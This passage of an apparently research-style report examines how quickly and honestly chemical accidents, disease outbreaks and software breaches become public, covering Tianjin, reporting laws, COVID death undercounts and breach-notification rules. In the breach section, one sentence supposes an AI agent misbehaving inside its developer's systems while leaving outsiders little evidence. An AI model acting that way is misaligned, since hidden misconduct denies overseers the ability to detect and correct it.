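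Despite the censorship, journalists reported that the warehouse held sodium cyanide, and on 16 August a general confirmed that there were hundreds of tonnes of it. Censors also tried to shape the tone of the coverage. Reporters Without Borders' *Authorities suppress "right to know" about Tianjin explosions* (2015) describes an effort by China's internet regulator to fill the news with heroic firefighters and moving rescues.

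The official inquiry was much franker than the press conferences. In February 2016 the State Council approved its findings, which Xinhua, the state news agency, summarised in *Report on the Special Major Fire and Explosion Accident*. Investigators concluded that nitrocellulose, a flammable compound, had dried out, heated up and caught fire, and that the fire had then set off a store of ammonium nitrate. They counted 165 dead and eight missing, listed what the warehouse had held and recommended punishment for more than a hundred people, many of them officials. Yet even after publishing the cause of the explosion, the government restricted who could talk about it. On the first anniversary police arrested about ten relatives of two dead firefighters after they came to the site to mourn, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A year after Tianjin blast* (2016).

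### Telling people before the accident

Seveso and Bhopal both led to laws that require companies to disclose their chemicals before an accident. The European Community adopted the first Seveso Directive in 1982, and later versions replaced it in 1996 and 2012. Operators that hold large amounts of dangerous substances must tell the authorities what they have, and those with the most must also prepare emergency plans and inform people living nearby. The United Nations University chapter concludes that if residents and officials at Seveso had known about the plant's processes beforehand, evacuation would probably have been faster and exposure lower. It describes a reduction in trauma as less certain.

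Governments must also report major accidents to the European Commission, which keeps them in a database called eMARS. An accident qualifies if, for example, it kills someone or puts six people at the site in hospital for at least a day. The directive encourages governments to add instructive near misses. The public entries leave out the company's name, so they help engineers prevent similar accidents more than they help residents find out what happened nearby.

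The United States passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, less than two years after Bhopal. Companies must tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they store, and they must report large releases immediately. They can withhold a chemical's identity from the public as a trade secret, but must give it to a doctor who needs it to treat a patient, which addresses part of what went wrong at Bhopal. The act also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of how much of each listed chemical a plant releases every year, based on figures the companies supply. A sudden leak that injures ten people may appear there months later as part of an annual total, so the inventory is a better guide to routine pollution than to accidents.

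American reporting laws still missed most serious chemical accidents. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates them, knew of 1,923 accidents between January 2009 and July 2019 that had killed someone or put someone in hospital. In *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020), the Board compared these with calls to the national hotline that several laws require companies to use, and found matches for only 253, or 13 percent. In 61 percent of those cases, the Board had already heard about the accident from the media. The hotline therefore alerted the Board before the media did in only about 99 cases, or 5 percent of the total.

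Many of the missing calls were probably not legally required, since some laws require a report only when a release exceeds a set quantity, and a smaller release can still kill. The Board's list relied heavily on first-day news stories, so its 1,923 accidents would not include any that both the hotline and reporters missed. For accidents dramatic enough to make the news, a free press provided most of the disclosure that the reporting laws were meant to provide.

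### Thirty years to write a reporting rule

Congress had told the Board in 1990 to require reports of its own. The Board did not open until 1998, and government watchdogs urged it in 2004 and again in 2008 to write the rule. It asked for comments in 2009, received 27 and issued nothing for a decade. Campaigners sued, and in February 2019 a judge gave the Board a year to finish the rule. It took effect on 23 March 2020, more than 29 years after Congress asked for it.

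Companies now have eight hours to report a release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage, up from four in the Board's draft. The Board also narrowed "serious injury" to cases involving death or hospital admission, after industry groups warned that a broader definition would produce thousands of reports a year.

The Chemical Safety Board expected about 200 accident reports a year. By late 2025 it had received 586 in total, a little over 100 a year, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*. Of these, 321 involved serious injuries and 90 involved deaths. The Board may have overestimated the number of qualifying accidents, or companies may be failing to report them. Coyle (2025), in *CSB Updates Accidental Release Reporting Data*, checked the database against news stories and listed six accidents from August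 to November 2025 that seemed to be missing, three as "probable" omissions and three as "possible" ones. He thinks some owners may never have heard of the Board, because many of these sites were outside what people usually call the chemical industry.

Trends are even harder to interpret. Painting & Coating Industry's *Reported Chemical Accidents Rise 60% Since 2021* (2026) counted 83 events in the Board's data for 2021 and 133 for 2025. Better compliance with a new rule could explain some of that rise without any change in safety. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs a separate programme for about 11,500 high-risk facilities, counted 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, and argues that existing precautions were already working. The two agencies cover different sites and years, so both counts could be right.

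Even after companies began reporting to the Board, the public had to wait for the information. The Board says it started posting basic details, such as the plant's name and whether anyone had died, only in July 2022. In January 2025 it began publishing short summaries with probable causes, and by February 2026 these covered 94 accidents (Chemical Safety Board, 2026), about a sixth of the reports it had received. The summaries rely on what the companies told the Board.

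A report after an accident also reveals some of the most useful information too late to help prevent that accident. In May 2026 a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Ten months earlier, an inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service". Investigators made that finding public after the accident, and ABC7 Chicago's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) reported it in August.

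The Board may not be able to do this work for much longer. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) warns that only two of the Board's five seats are filled and that one member alone could not approve investigation reports. Both members' terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness* (2026). In April 2026, the White House proposed closing the agency, its sixth attempt to do so across President Trump's two terms. Congress rejected the earlier attempts, but in May a House subcommittee approved a bill that would cut the Board's 2027 budget by more than 41 percent, according to Safety+Health's *'What does improve safety is people,' Chemical Safety Board member says* (2026).

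Americans have also lost an easy way to look up the risks near their homes. In April 2025 the EPA took down a website with the safety records and hazardous substances of nearly 12,000 facilities. Industry groups had asked for the removal, citing security, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*. A rule that the agency proposed in February 2026 would end plants' duty to answer requests from the public. The agency would offer a data tool without maps, which people could search only by county or facility name, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The rule was still a proposal in July.

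The security worry has some basis, because a map of worst-case releases could help someone choose a target. But the EPA acknowledged in its proposal that it knew of no new data linking publication to more crime or deliberate releases. Chernila and Pacenza (2026) quote that admission in *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, a submission from a network that campaigns for access to environmental data. They add that the risk plan for a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, was already offline when the refinery exploded in March 2026.

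### How much the political system mattered

The democracies were not consistently faster than China at confirming what had escaped. Confirmation took hours for the gas at Bhopal, four days for the cyanide at Tianjin, ten days for the pollution of the Songhua, and between ten and sixteen days for the dioxin at Seveso. This comparison is slightly unfair to Italy, because finding traces of dioxin takes a specialised laboratory, whereas the Tianjin warehouse held hundreds of tonnes of cyanide. It also makes India's response look better than it was, because doctors there had a name for the gas but little idea how to treat the poisoning. Still, each operator was better placed than anyone else to know what it had made or stored, and elections and newspapers did not automatically give outsiders that knowledge.

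The political system mattered more once people began asking questions. In Harbin, the company stayed silent and the city government gave a false story, and at Tianjin censors held back reporters who were making progress. Bhopal's survivors could organise and campaign for decades, and American campaigners could sue a federal agency and win. But these freedoms took a long time to produce results, and they did not stop the EPA from withdrawing information it had already published.

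Public inventories could have helped in all four places, because doctors and fire crews would not have had to rely on the operator for information during the emergency. But inventories depend on companies reporting accurately. The Tianjin warehouse held far more cyanide than the rules allowed, and its owners would have had a strong reason to file a false inventory, because an honest one would have exposed them long before the fire.

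## Do authoritarian governments report disease outbreaks later or less accurately?

After an epidemic, researchers can check official figures in a way that is rarely possible after a chemical leak. A government can choose which deaths to attribute to the disease, but it has a harder time hiding the total number of deaths, because families need death certificates for burials, pensions and inheritances. Excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, therefore give a rough check on the official toll. If 100,000 people die in a country in a normal year and 130,000 die in a pandemic year, the excess is 30,000. A government that reported 10,000 deaths from the disease probably missed about two-thirds of them, unless something else also raised the number of deaths that year.

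COVID-19 made it possible to compare reported deaths with excess deaths in many countries at once. According to *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, produced for the World Health Organization (WHO), there were an estimated 14.83 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, 2.74 times the number of COVID-19 deaths that governments reported.

### Three tests of the COVID-19 figures

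In *Regime type and data manipulation*, Wigley (2024) used three tests to examine whether autocracies were more likely to have manipulated their COVID-19 figures. First, he divided each country's excess deaths by its reported COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021. Second, he used Benford's law, which says that in many sets of numbers that grow over time, about 30 percent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. People who invent figures often fail to reproduce that pattern. Third, he looked for daily counts that were too smooth. If a country averages 100 deaths a day, chance alone should move the daily count up or down by about ten, so several weeks of counts like 99, 101 and 100 suggest that someone altered the figures.

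An honest government can still do badly on the first test if it has few laboratories, so Wigley controlled for income, hospital capacity, the state's ability to collect statistics, and the age and health of the population. He had excess-death estimates for up to 197 states and daily counts for up to 201, but the regressions with all the controls covered about 167.

More democratic countries did better on all three tests. In estimates that Wigley released in 2022, a rise of 0.1 on a democracy index running from 0 to 1 was associated with a 5.8 percent lower undercount (95 percent interval, 1.9 to 9.5 percent). The same rise was associated with a 2.3 percent smaller departure from Benford's law and a 3.5 percent lower score for suspicious smoothness. The regression coefficients seem to imply reductions two to three times as large, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.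 The result for undercounting held when he used other measures of democracy and other estimates of excess deaths, including one set restricted to countries with fairly complete death records. In the final paper, he used machine learning to compare features of democracy and found that a lack of independent opposition parties and of free and fair elections best predicted deliberate undercounting.

But the political system explained only a modest part of the undercount. Of the variation that Wigley's model explained, democracy accounted for about 12 percent, the capacity of the health system for 31 percent and the population's vulnerability to the disease for 28 percent. He considered the evidence suggestive, because some unmeasured difference between countries could still explain the result. The evidence also does not show how much of the manipulation took place in national capitals, since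 local officials may mislead their superiors, as *Encouraged to Cheat* (2022) argues they do in Russia's regions.

Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, are wary of Benford tests because Benford's law works well only when numbers span a very wide range, and most countries' daily death counts do not. They instead studied the gap between excess and official deaths. Among the 93 countries that reported total deaths, the monthly gap was 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people larger in the most autocratic than in the most democratic, after controls. They could not prove that any particular government except Belarus's intended to mislead. Belarus never reported more than 11 deaths a day before 18 August 2021, and they considered its figures plainly fabricated.

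Some governments avoided publishing figures that others could check. Turkey stopped releasing its total number of deaths. Tanzania long denied that it had any COVID-19 cases. One estimate put its excess deaths by the end of 2021 at 180 times its reported toll.

### Autocracy, secrecy or missing records?

*Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* (Annaka, 2021) seems to contradict these results. Annaka compared the COVID-19 deaths that 108 countries had reported by 12 December 2020. Democracies had reported more, but neither of his two measures of democracy remained statistically significant once he controlled for other factors. Transparency remained significant, as measured by Hollyer and colleagues' index of the data that governments give the World Bank. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of that index was associated with about 36 percent more reported deaths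 per million people.

The findings contradict each other less than they appear to. Annaka studied reported deaths, whereas Wigley, like Neumayer and Plümper, studied how much deaths were underreported. Annaka also compared equally transparent countries, which removes part of the effect of democracy if elections and a free press make governments more transparent. His transparency index does correlate with both of his democracy measures, at 0.40 and 0.55. His result is good evidence that a habit of publishing data matters in its own right, but weaker evidence that the political system doesn't. It also relies on an index that ends in 2010, and he controlled for confirmed cases, which a secretive government could understate as easily as deaths.

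Timing helps separate manipulation from other explanations. In *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate*, Cassan and Van Steenvoort (2021) followed 137 countries through the first year of the pandemic. Autocracies reported fewer deaths from the beginning, but in the first months their younger populations and other existing differences explained almost all of the gap. The gap that opened later in the year remained after controlling for the same differences. They estimated that manipulation hid about 400,000 deaths, or 13 percent of the total, by the end of that year. This estimate assumes that the controls captured every other reason for the later gap.

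Many countries also lack the records needed to count deaths accurately. Almost half of all countries had too little data to track excess deaths directly, so the WHO estimates use statistical models for them.

India greatly undercounted its COVID-19 deaths in 2021, although no one has proved a cover-up. The government reported 335,004 deaths from the disease that year, and did not release the year's death registrations until May 2025. *India's death toll in 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Salvatore, Wahl and Mukherjee, 2025) calculates about 2.4 million excess deaths from those registrations, or 7.2 times the official toll. The ratio was below 2 in Kerala and Goa and about 43 in Gujarat. Nearly half of the people whose deaths were registered that year had received no medical attention when they died, so often no doctor could have certified the cause. The paper attributes the undercount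 mostly to weak surveillance and registration. But the four-year delay also meant that Indians voted in the 2024 general election without the figures. Researchers disagree about whether India is still a democracy, and V-Dem, the project whose index Wigley used, has classified it as an electoral autocracy since 2021.

Richer democracies also undercounted deaths. Researchers estimated that up to 155,000 American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021 went unrecognised, about 16 percent of the total, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). Many of these people died outside hospital without being tested. The researchers also cited local coroners and political pressure over how to record causes of death.

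*Manipulation of information in times of crisis* (Karlinsky and Shayo, 2026) finds that weak death registration cannot explain most of the global gap between reported and actual COVID-19 deaths. The study uses death records from 134 countries. Local journalists obtained some of these records through freedom-of-information laws, according to Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World's Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*. The 134 countries reported 5.08 million COVID-19 deaths, but the actual toll was 12.47 million. Between 45 and 55 percent of governments misreported, and misreporting was worse where governments faced few institutional constraints. The sample excludes countries without usable death records, so it probably understates the role of weak registration worldwide.

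Karlinsky and Shayo also found more misreporting in countries that held elections during the pandemic. A government facing voters has an extra reason to hide bad news, so elections may keep the figures accurate only where the opposition, courts or press can check them. Saito likewise found that the gap between excess and official deaths was related to how closely the legislature oversees the executive.

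### Sverdlovsk, SARS and Wuhan

Death statistics show how accurately governments reported outbreaks, but they are little help in measuring delay. Three outbreaks in the Soviet Union and China show how long early warnings took to become public and who disclosed them.

| Outbreak | First knowledge | First official report | First public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax in Sverdlovsk | April 1979: doctors identify anthrax | April 1979: local warnings blame infected meat | Winter of 1979–80: émigré press abroad reports an accident; May 1992: Russia's president admits the military caused it |
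| SARS | January 2003: provincial experts describe a new pneumonia | 11 February 2003: Guangdong announces 305 cases | 8 February 2003: text messages spread in Guangdong; 8 April: a surgeon reveals the scale in Beijing |
| COVID-19 | 27 December 2019: a Wuhan doctor reports unusual cases | 31 December 2019: Wuhan announces 27 cases | 30 December 2019: internal notices leak online; 20 January 2020: officials confirm spread between people |

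On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a closed city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities acknowledged the disease to residents and vaccinated people, but they blamed the outbreak on meat from sick animals, which was plausible because anthrax infects livestock. The security police took the hospital records, but two pathologists kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies.

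The United States raised the outbreak publicly in March 1980, and Moscow repeated the story about meat. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought it might be true. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, Meselson's team went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The pathologists' samples showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The false explanation had gone uncorrected for 13 years, even though foreign governments had known about the outbreak for most of that time.

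The first known patient with SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, fell ill in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. Provincial experts described the disease in a report in late January 2003. Chinese rules treated information about epidemics as a state secret until the health ministry released it, and the report was marked top secret, so only senior officials could read it.

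According to the Transparency Policy Project, the first news of the outbreak came from millions of phone and internet messages and from private reporting systems such as ProMED, an e-mail service doctors use to share news of outbreaks. Those reports led WHO to question the Chinese government, which then acknowledged the outbreak. By the time WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, an infected doctor from Guangdong had already passed the virus to other guests at a Hong Kong hotel, who carried it abroad.

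Officials continued to understate the number of SARS cases in Beijing. On 3 April the health minister said the city had 12 patients and was safe to visit. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, knew of about 60 at a single army hospital and wrote to two television stations, which did not broadcast his letter. Time magazine published his account on 8 April. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's total from 37 to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor. SARS eventually killed 774 people worldwide.

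After SARS, China built an electronic system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to Beijing. The first official announcement about COVID-19 came much sooner than the first about SARS, four days after a doctor in Wuhan reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia. But officials took far longer to disclose what residents most needed to know, that the disease spread between people. On 1 January 2020, Wuhan police announced that they had disciplined eight people for spreading rumours. Two days later they reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned his former classmates in a private chat group.

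Scientists faced similar restrictions. In early January the national health commission told laboratories not to publish information about the virus without permission. Several laboratories had already sequenced its genome when a team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen published it on 11 January through an Australian colleague. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification". Meanwhile, Wuhan reported no new cases for more than a week as political congresses met there. Senior health officials privately warned of a serious epidemic on 14 January, six days before an expert confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people.

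It isn't clear how much of this came from deliberate concealment. Doctors did not understand the virus at first, and a government that waits for good evidence of human transmission will always be a little late. But the authorities could have let Li warn his colleagues without waiting for more evidence.

### Mad cows and dairy farms

In November 1986, British government veterinarians recognised a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". In the first half of 1987, the agriculture ministry restricted what its scientists could tell outsiders, partly because it worried about exports. The first scientific description appeared that October, almost a year after the discovery. That delay was much longer than the one before Wuhan's first announcement, though BSE was a slow-developing cattle disease that nobody yet knew could infect people.

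Ministers then spent years assuring the public that British beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his small daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. The government had, however, banned the suspected feed in 1988 and begun keeping cattle brains and spinal cords out of human food in 1989. On 20 March 1996 it announced that BSE had probably caused a new fatal brain disease in ten young people. That disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

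An official inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". Ministers and officials had believed that the risk to people was remote, and they had played it down to avoid an overreaction. At Sverdlovsk, by contrast, officials knew that a weapons laboratory stood upwind of the victims. But the British ministry, which was responsible for both food safety and farmers' interests, still gave the public a more confident message than the science supported. A free press reported the critics' doubts for years but could not resolve them.

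The American response to H5N1 bird flu in 2024 was slow for a different reason: the virus probably spread among dairy cows for two or three months before anyone identified it. In February, veterinarians in Texas noticed cows that were eating less and giving thick, discoloured milk. The federal agriculture department announced on 25 March that the cause was H5N1, which scientists had not previously found in cattle. Later genetic studies suggested that the virus had entered the herds around the turn of the year.

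After officials identified the virus, testing was limited and the published data lacked detail. Farmers did not have to test healthy cows and could lose sales if the virus was found, and many farmworkers were immigrants with reason to avoid officials. The agriculture department released a large batch of genetic sequences on 21 April, but without the collection dates and places that scientists needed to track the virus. It did not require tests for milking cows crossing state lines until the end of April, or order national testing of raw milk until December. A government study of 115 dairy workers in Michigan and Colorado found that eight had antibodies from a recent infection, which suggests that the official count of human cases was too low.

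American scientists could complain publicly about the missing details, reporters printed their complaints, and police did not reprimand the Texas veterinarians. These were advantages over Wuhan, but farms that had never tested still had no results to report. From July 2024 the government paid farmers for milk lost to the disease, which made honest reporting less expensive for them.

### What governments must tell WHO

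The International Health Regulations are the main international rules on reporting outbreaks. Before 2005, they required governments to notify WHO of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO began revising them in 1995 after countries complied unevenly during outbreaks of cholera in Peru, plague in India and Ebola in Zaire, according to *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, a briefing note. SARS made the negotiations more urgent because the old list did not cover new diseases. Governments adopted the new regulations in 2005, and they took effect in June 2007.

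Under the 2005 rules, a country that learns of an urgent event must assess it within 48 hours. Officials consider four questions:

- Could it seriously affect public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. Countries must also report smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and human infection with a new type of influenza, regardless of the answers. The duty covers human health, so an infected farmworker triggered it but sick cows in Texas did not.

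The 24-hour deadline starts when officials finish their assessment, which may be long after the first patient falls ill. A government can therefore delay its report by putting off the assessment or by not investigating.

The regulations also let WHO collect reports from news media, doctors or other countries and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If it refuses to cooperate and the danger is serious enough, WHO may share the information with other countries. Leaks and reports from foreign observers can therefore lead to formal disclosure. WHO used this process after its staff found the Wuhan government's announcement online on 31 December 2019. It asked Beijing for details the next day, and China replied on 3 January, about two days later.

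WHO cannot inspect a country without its consent or fine one that breaks the rules. It must also normally keep notifications confidential at first.

Governments adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations in June 2024, which took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. Governments also created a committee to help countries comply and promised more help with funding and medical supplies. The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO stayed the same, and the committee cannot punish countries that break the rules. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

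### How long outbreaks take to become known

Outbreaks have become public faster since the 1990s. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* discusses a study by Chan and colleagues of 281 outbreaks that WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from 29.5 days in 1996 to 13.5 in 2009, and the median time to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19. Most of the delay seems to have come before anyone recognised the outbreak, although subtracting one median from another gives only a rough estimate.

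*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the period by five years and found that the improvement had slowed. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* traced who first told the public about 398 outbreaks from 1996 to 2009, and found that government sources had become quicker. Governments may have sped up because of SARS, the new regulations, or the knowledge that someone else would probably publish first. All these figures cover only outbreaks that WHO eventually confirmed, so they exclude any that a government successfully hid.

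Even an open and fast response can be too slow to contain a virus. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, quicker testing of two Californian samples could have brought the global alert forward by about a week, to 18 April, according to *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*. By that date, the virus had already spread throughout Mexico and the United States.

### The price of reporting

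A country that reports an outbreak promptly gives other countries time to prepare, but they may respond by closing their borders to it. Such restrictions hurt the country that disclosed the outbreak, while much of the benefit of disclosure goes to foreigners. Peru lost an estimated $770 million in trade and tourism because of its 1991 cholera epidemic.

Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, tested whether governments report outbreaks late because they can't detect them or because they fear the consequences. Using data on how quickly governments reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, she found evidence that unwillingness, as well as inability, causes delay. Better laboratories alone would therefore not end late reporting, and a reluctant government might even use them to detect more outbreaks that it then conceals.

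Meningitis in Africa is a useful test because the incentives to report it changed twice. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* tracked reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and fewer countries reported meningitis. After a large epidemic in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks, and some that had reported none began reporting them. Surveillance may also have improved in the 1990s, but that would not explain the earlier fall in reporting.

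Southern Africa faced the penalty for disclosure in 2021. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus, and South Africa announced it on 25 November, within about two weeks of the first samples. Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed their own restrictions. WHO named the variant Omicron and advised against travel bans. South Africa's foreign ministry described the restrictions as "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Local scientists warned that the flight suspensions were delaying deliveries of the chemicals they needed to study the variant.

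Omicron had already left southern Africa when governments imposed the bans. Dutch scientists later found it in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement. The United States did not ban travellers from the Netherlands, yet it kept its ban on eight southern African countries until 31 December. Governments did have a reason to impose the bans, because nobody yet knew how dangerous Omicron was and even a short delay would let more people get booster vaccinations.

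## Who finds out when software is breached?

Software breaches resemble AI failures more closely than reactor accidents, chemical leaks or epidemics do. An intruder who copies a customer database leaves the original in place, so the company can keep operating normally and its customers notice nothing. The best evidence is in the company's own logs. A customer who later finds strange charges on a card usually can't tell which of the many shops that had the number was breached. An AI agent that misbehaves inside its developer's systems may leave outsiders just as little evidence.

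Companies overlook breaches too. Intruders got into the reservation system of the hotel group Starwood in 2014 and stayed until September 2018, two years after Marriott bought the company. In 2015, no disclosure law could have revealed the breach, because Starwood did not know about it.

### Who learns about a breach by law

California's breach-notification law, in force since July 2003, was the first in the United States to make companies tell people that an intruder had obtained their personal data. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that fraudsters had obtained their records. It notified about 110,000 people in other states only after their attorneys general protested. Every state had a similar law by 2018. Many also require companies to notify the state's attorney general, and some attorneys general post these notices online, where reporters can read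 them. But the laws cover personal data, such as Social Security numbers, so they don't require a company that loses its source code or the weights of an AI model to notify anyone.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, an organisation must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must tell the affected people only if the risk to them is high, and it does not have to tell the general public. Some authorities also treat their fines as confidential, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026).

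Since December 2023, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule has required companies listed on American stock exchanges to report a cyber incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. As with WHO's 24-hour deadline, a company can gain time by taking longer to assess the incident, although the SEC forbids unreasonable delay.

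Congress passed another reporting law in 2022, which will require organisations that run critical infrastructure to report to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, but not to the public. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. *US*, a news feature (Poireault, 2026), cites an estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. The law also protects organisations that report, by exempting their reports from freedom-of-information requests and barring their use as evidence in enforcement actions. CISA missed two target dates for the final rule and had not issued it by 28 September 2026.

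| Law | Deadline | Who learns about the breach |
|---|---|---|
| US state laws | Varies by state | Affected people, and often the attorney general |
| GDPR | 72 hours after becoming aware | The regulator, and affected people if the risk is high |
| SEC rule | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Anyone who reads the filing |
| US critical infrastructure law (rule pending in September 2026) | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | CISA |

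The SEC rule, the only one of the four that always informs the general public, may not last. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has signalled that he doubts its usefulness, according to Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025). Five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to repeal it in May 2025. Their main objection, as summarised by LexBlog, is that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting intended to protect infrastructure and warn potential victims. They asked again in April 2026, in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). There they also object to the SEC's separate requirement for annual statements on cybersecurity, and argue that much of the detail is "more appropriately shared confidentially with regulators".

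By July the SEC had announced no proposal that named the incident rule. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses SEC's 2026 Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) lists a general "rationalization of disclosure practices", planned for October, which could affect the incident rule.

The associations are right that an early announcement can attract more attackers before the company has repaired its systems. Criminals have also tried to use disclosure duties as leverage. In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV complained to the SEC that its victim, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack, although the SEC's rule had not yet taken effect. Still, if the SEC repealed its rule and CISA finished its own, the federal government would learn about many more breaches and investors would probably learn about fewer.

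### One European law, very different counts

Organisations in the EU and a few neighbouring countries follow almost the same GDPR text but report breaches at very different rates. The law firm DLA Piper found that Dutch organisations sent their regulator about 224 notifications per 100,000 people in the year to 27 January 2026. The rate was 167 in Denmark, 113 in Ireland, 41 in Germany, 14 in France, 4 in Italy and 1.4 in Romania.

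If Dutch and Romanian organisations suffered breaches equally often, and the Dutch reported all of theirs, the Romanians would be reporting one in 163. The real frequencies surely differ, since the Netherlands has a more digital economy, but it is harder to believe that Dutch organisations lose data 55 times as often per head as Italian ones.

Reporting rates vary partly because views differ on what is worth reporting. The Dutch regulator has found that many of the breaches reported to it involve a letter or e-mail sent to the wrong person. An Italian company might consider such a mistake harmless and record it only in its own files. Dutch organisations also had practice, because a national law had required them to report breaches since January 2016. Ireland's rate may be high partly because many multinational companies have their European headquarters there and report to the Irish regulator.

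Some of the spread may come from how notifications were counted. Several regulators, including the Dutch one, had not published full figures for the year, so DLA Piper extrapolated from part of it. Some had also changed how they recorded notifications. In one year, Bulgaria's total rose from 38 to 382 and France's from 4,377 to 9,335. Hacking is unlikely to have increased tenfold in Bulgaria, so either more organisations began to report or the regulator began to count differently.

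Fear of punishment could raise or lower the notification rate. A company risks a fine if it hides a breach, but reporting one may prompt the regulator to look at its security. Ireland's regulator has imposed over €4 billion in fines, by far the most in Europe, and still receives many notifications. But its largest fines fell on big technology companies, so they are weak evidence of how an ordinary Irish employer weighs the risk.

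The political system explains little of the ranking. Hungary, which the V-Dem project classed as an electoral autocracy, had a rate of 6.9, higher than Spain's or Italy's. We therefore can't use the count to judge how good security is.

Across all the countries in the survey, notifications rose by 22 percent, to an average of 443 a day. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring organisations to notify regulators only about high-risk breaches, and giving them 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Regulators would have more time for serious cases, but would no longer be told about less serious breaches, which organisations currently must report to regulators and not to the people affected.

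### Attacks that companies kept quiet

Counts of notifications leave out the attacks that companies chose not to report. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) used share prices to study what companies withheld. It examined 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015, and who had revealed each one. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47, an outsider exposed the attack after the company had known about it for at least two days and said nothing. Outsiders discovered the other 86, which the companies treated as immaterial.

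In the month after news of an attack came out, share prices fell by an average of 0.72 percent if the company had disclosed the attack and 3.56 percent if it had withheld it. Companies appear to have hidden the worse attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, but Amir and colleagues found the same pattern after trying to remove that effect. Other measures of damage also suggest that withheld attacks were worse, though less strongly. On a ten-point severity index, withheld attacks averaged 4.9 and disclosed ones 4.3. The companies' own damage estimates were about three times as high for withheld attacks, but only 32 estimates were available across the two groups.

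They also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before a manager discloses an attack. When a company is silent, investors mark its shares down slightly in case it is hiding one. The markdown equals the chance that the company is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks. A manager gains from disclosure only if the attack would cost less than the markdown.

The estimate uses 3.56 percent as the average damage of a hidden attack. Disclosed attacks cost 0.72 percent on average. If those losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss that a manager will admit, the largest is twice the average, or 1.44 percent, which is 40 percent of 3.56. On this estimate, managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is at least a 40 percent chance that one has happened. The figure is rough because the 0.72 percent fall was small enough to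 be due to chance.

The companies that withheld attacks were followed by fewer analysts, an average of about 10 compared with 14, and had more recorded weaknesses in their financial controls. Outsiders were therefore less likely to catch them, which made concealment less risky.

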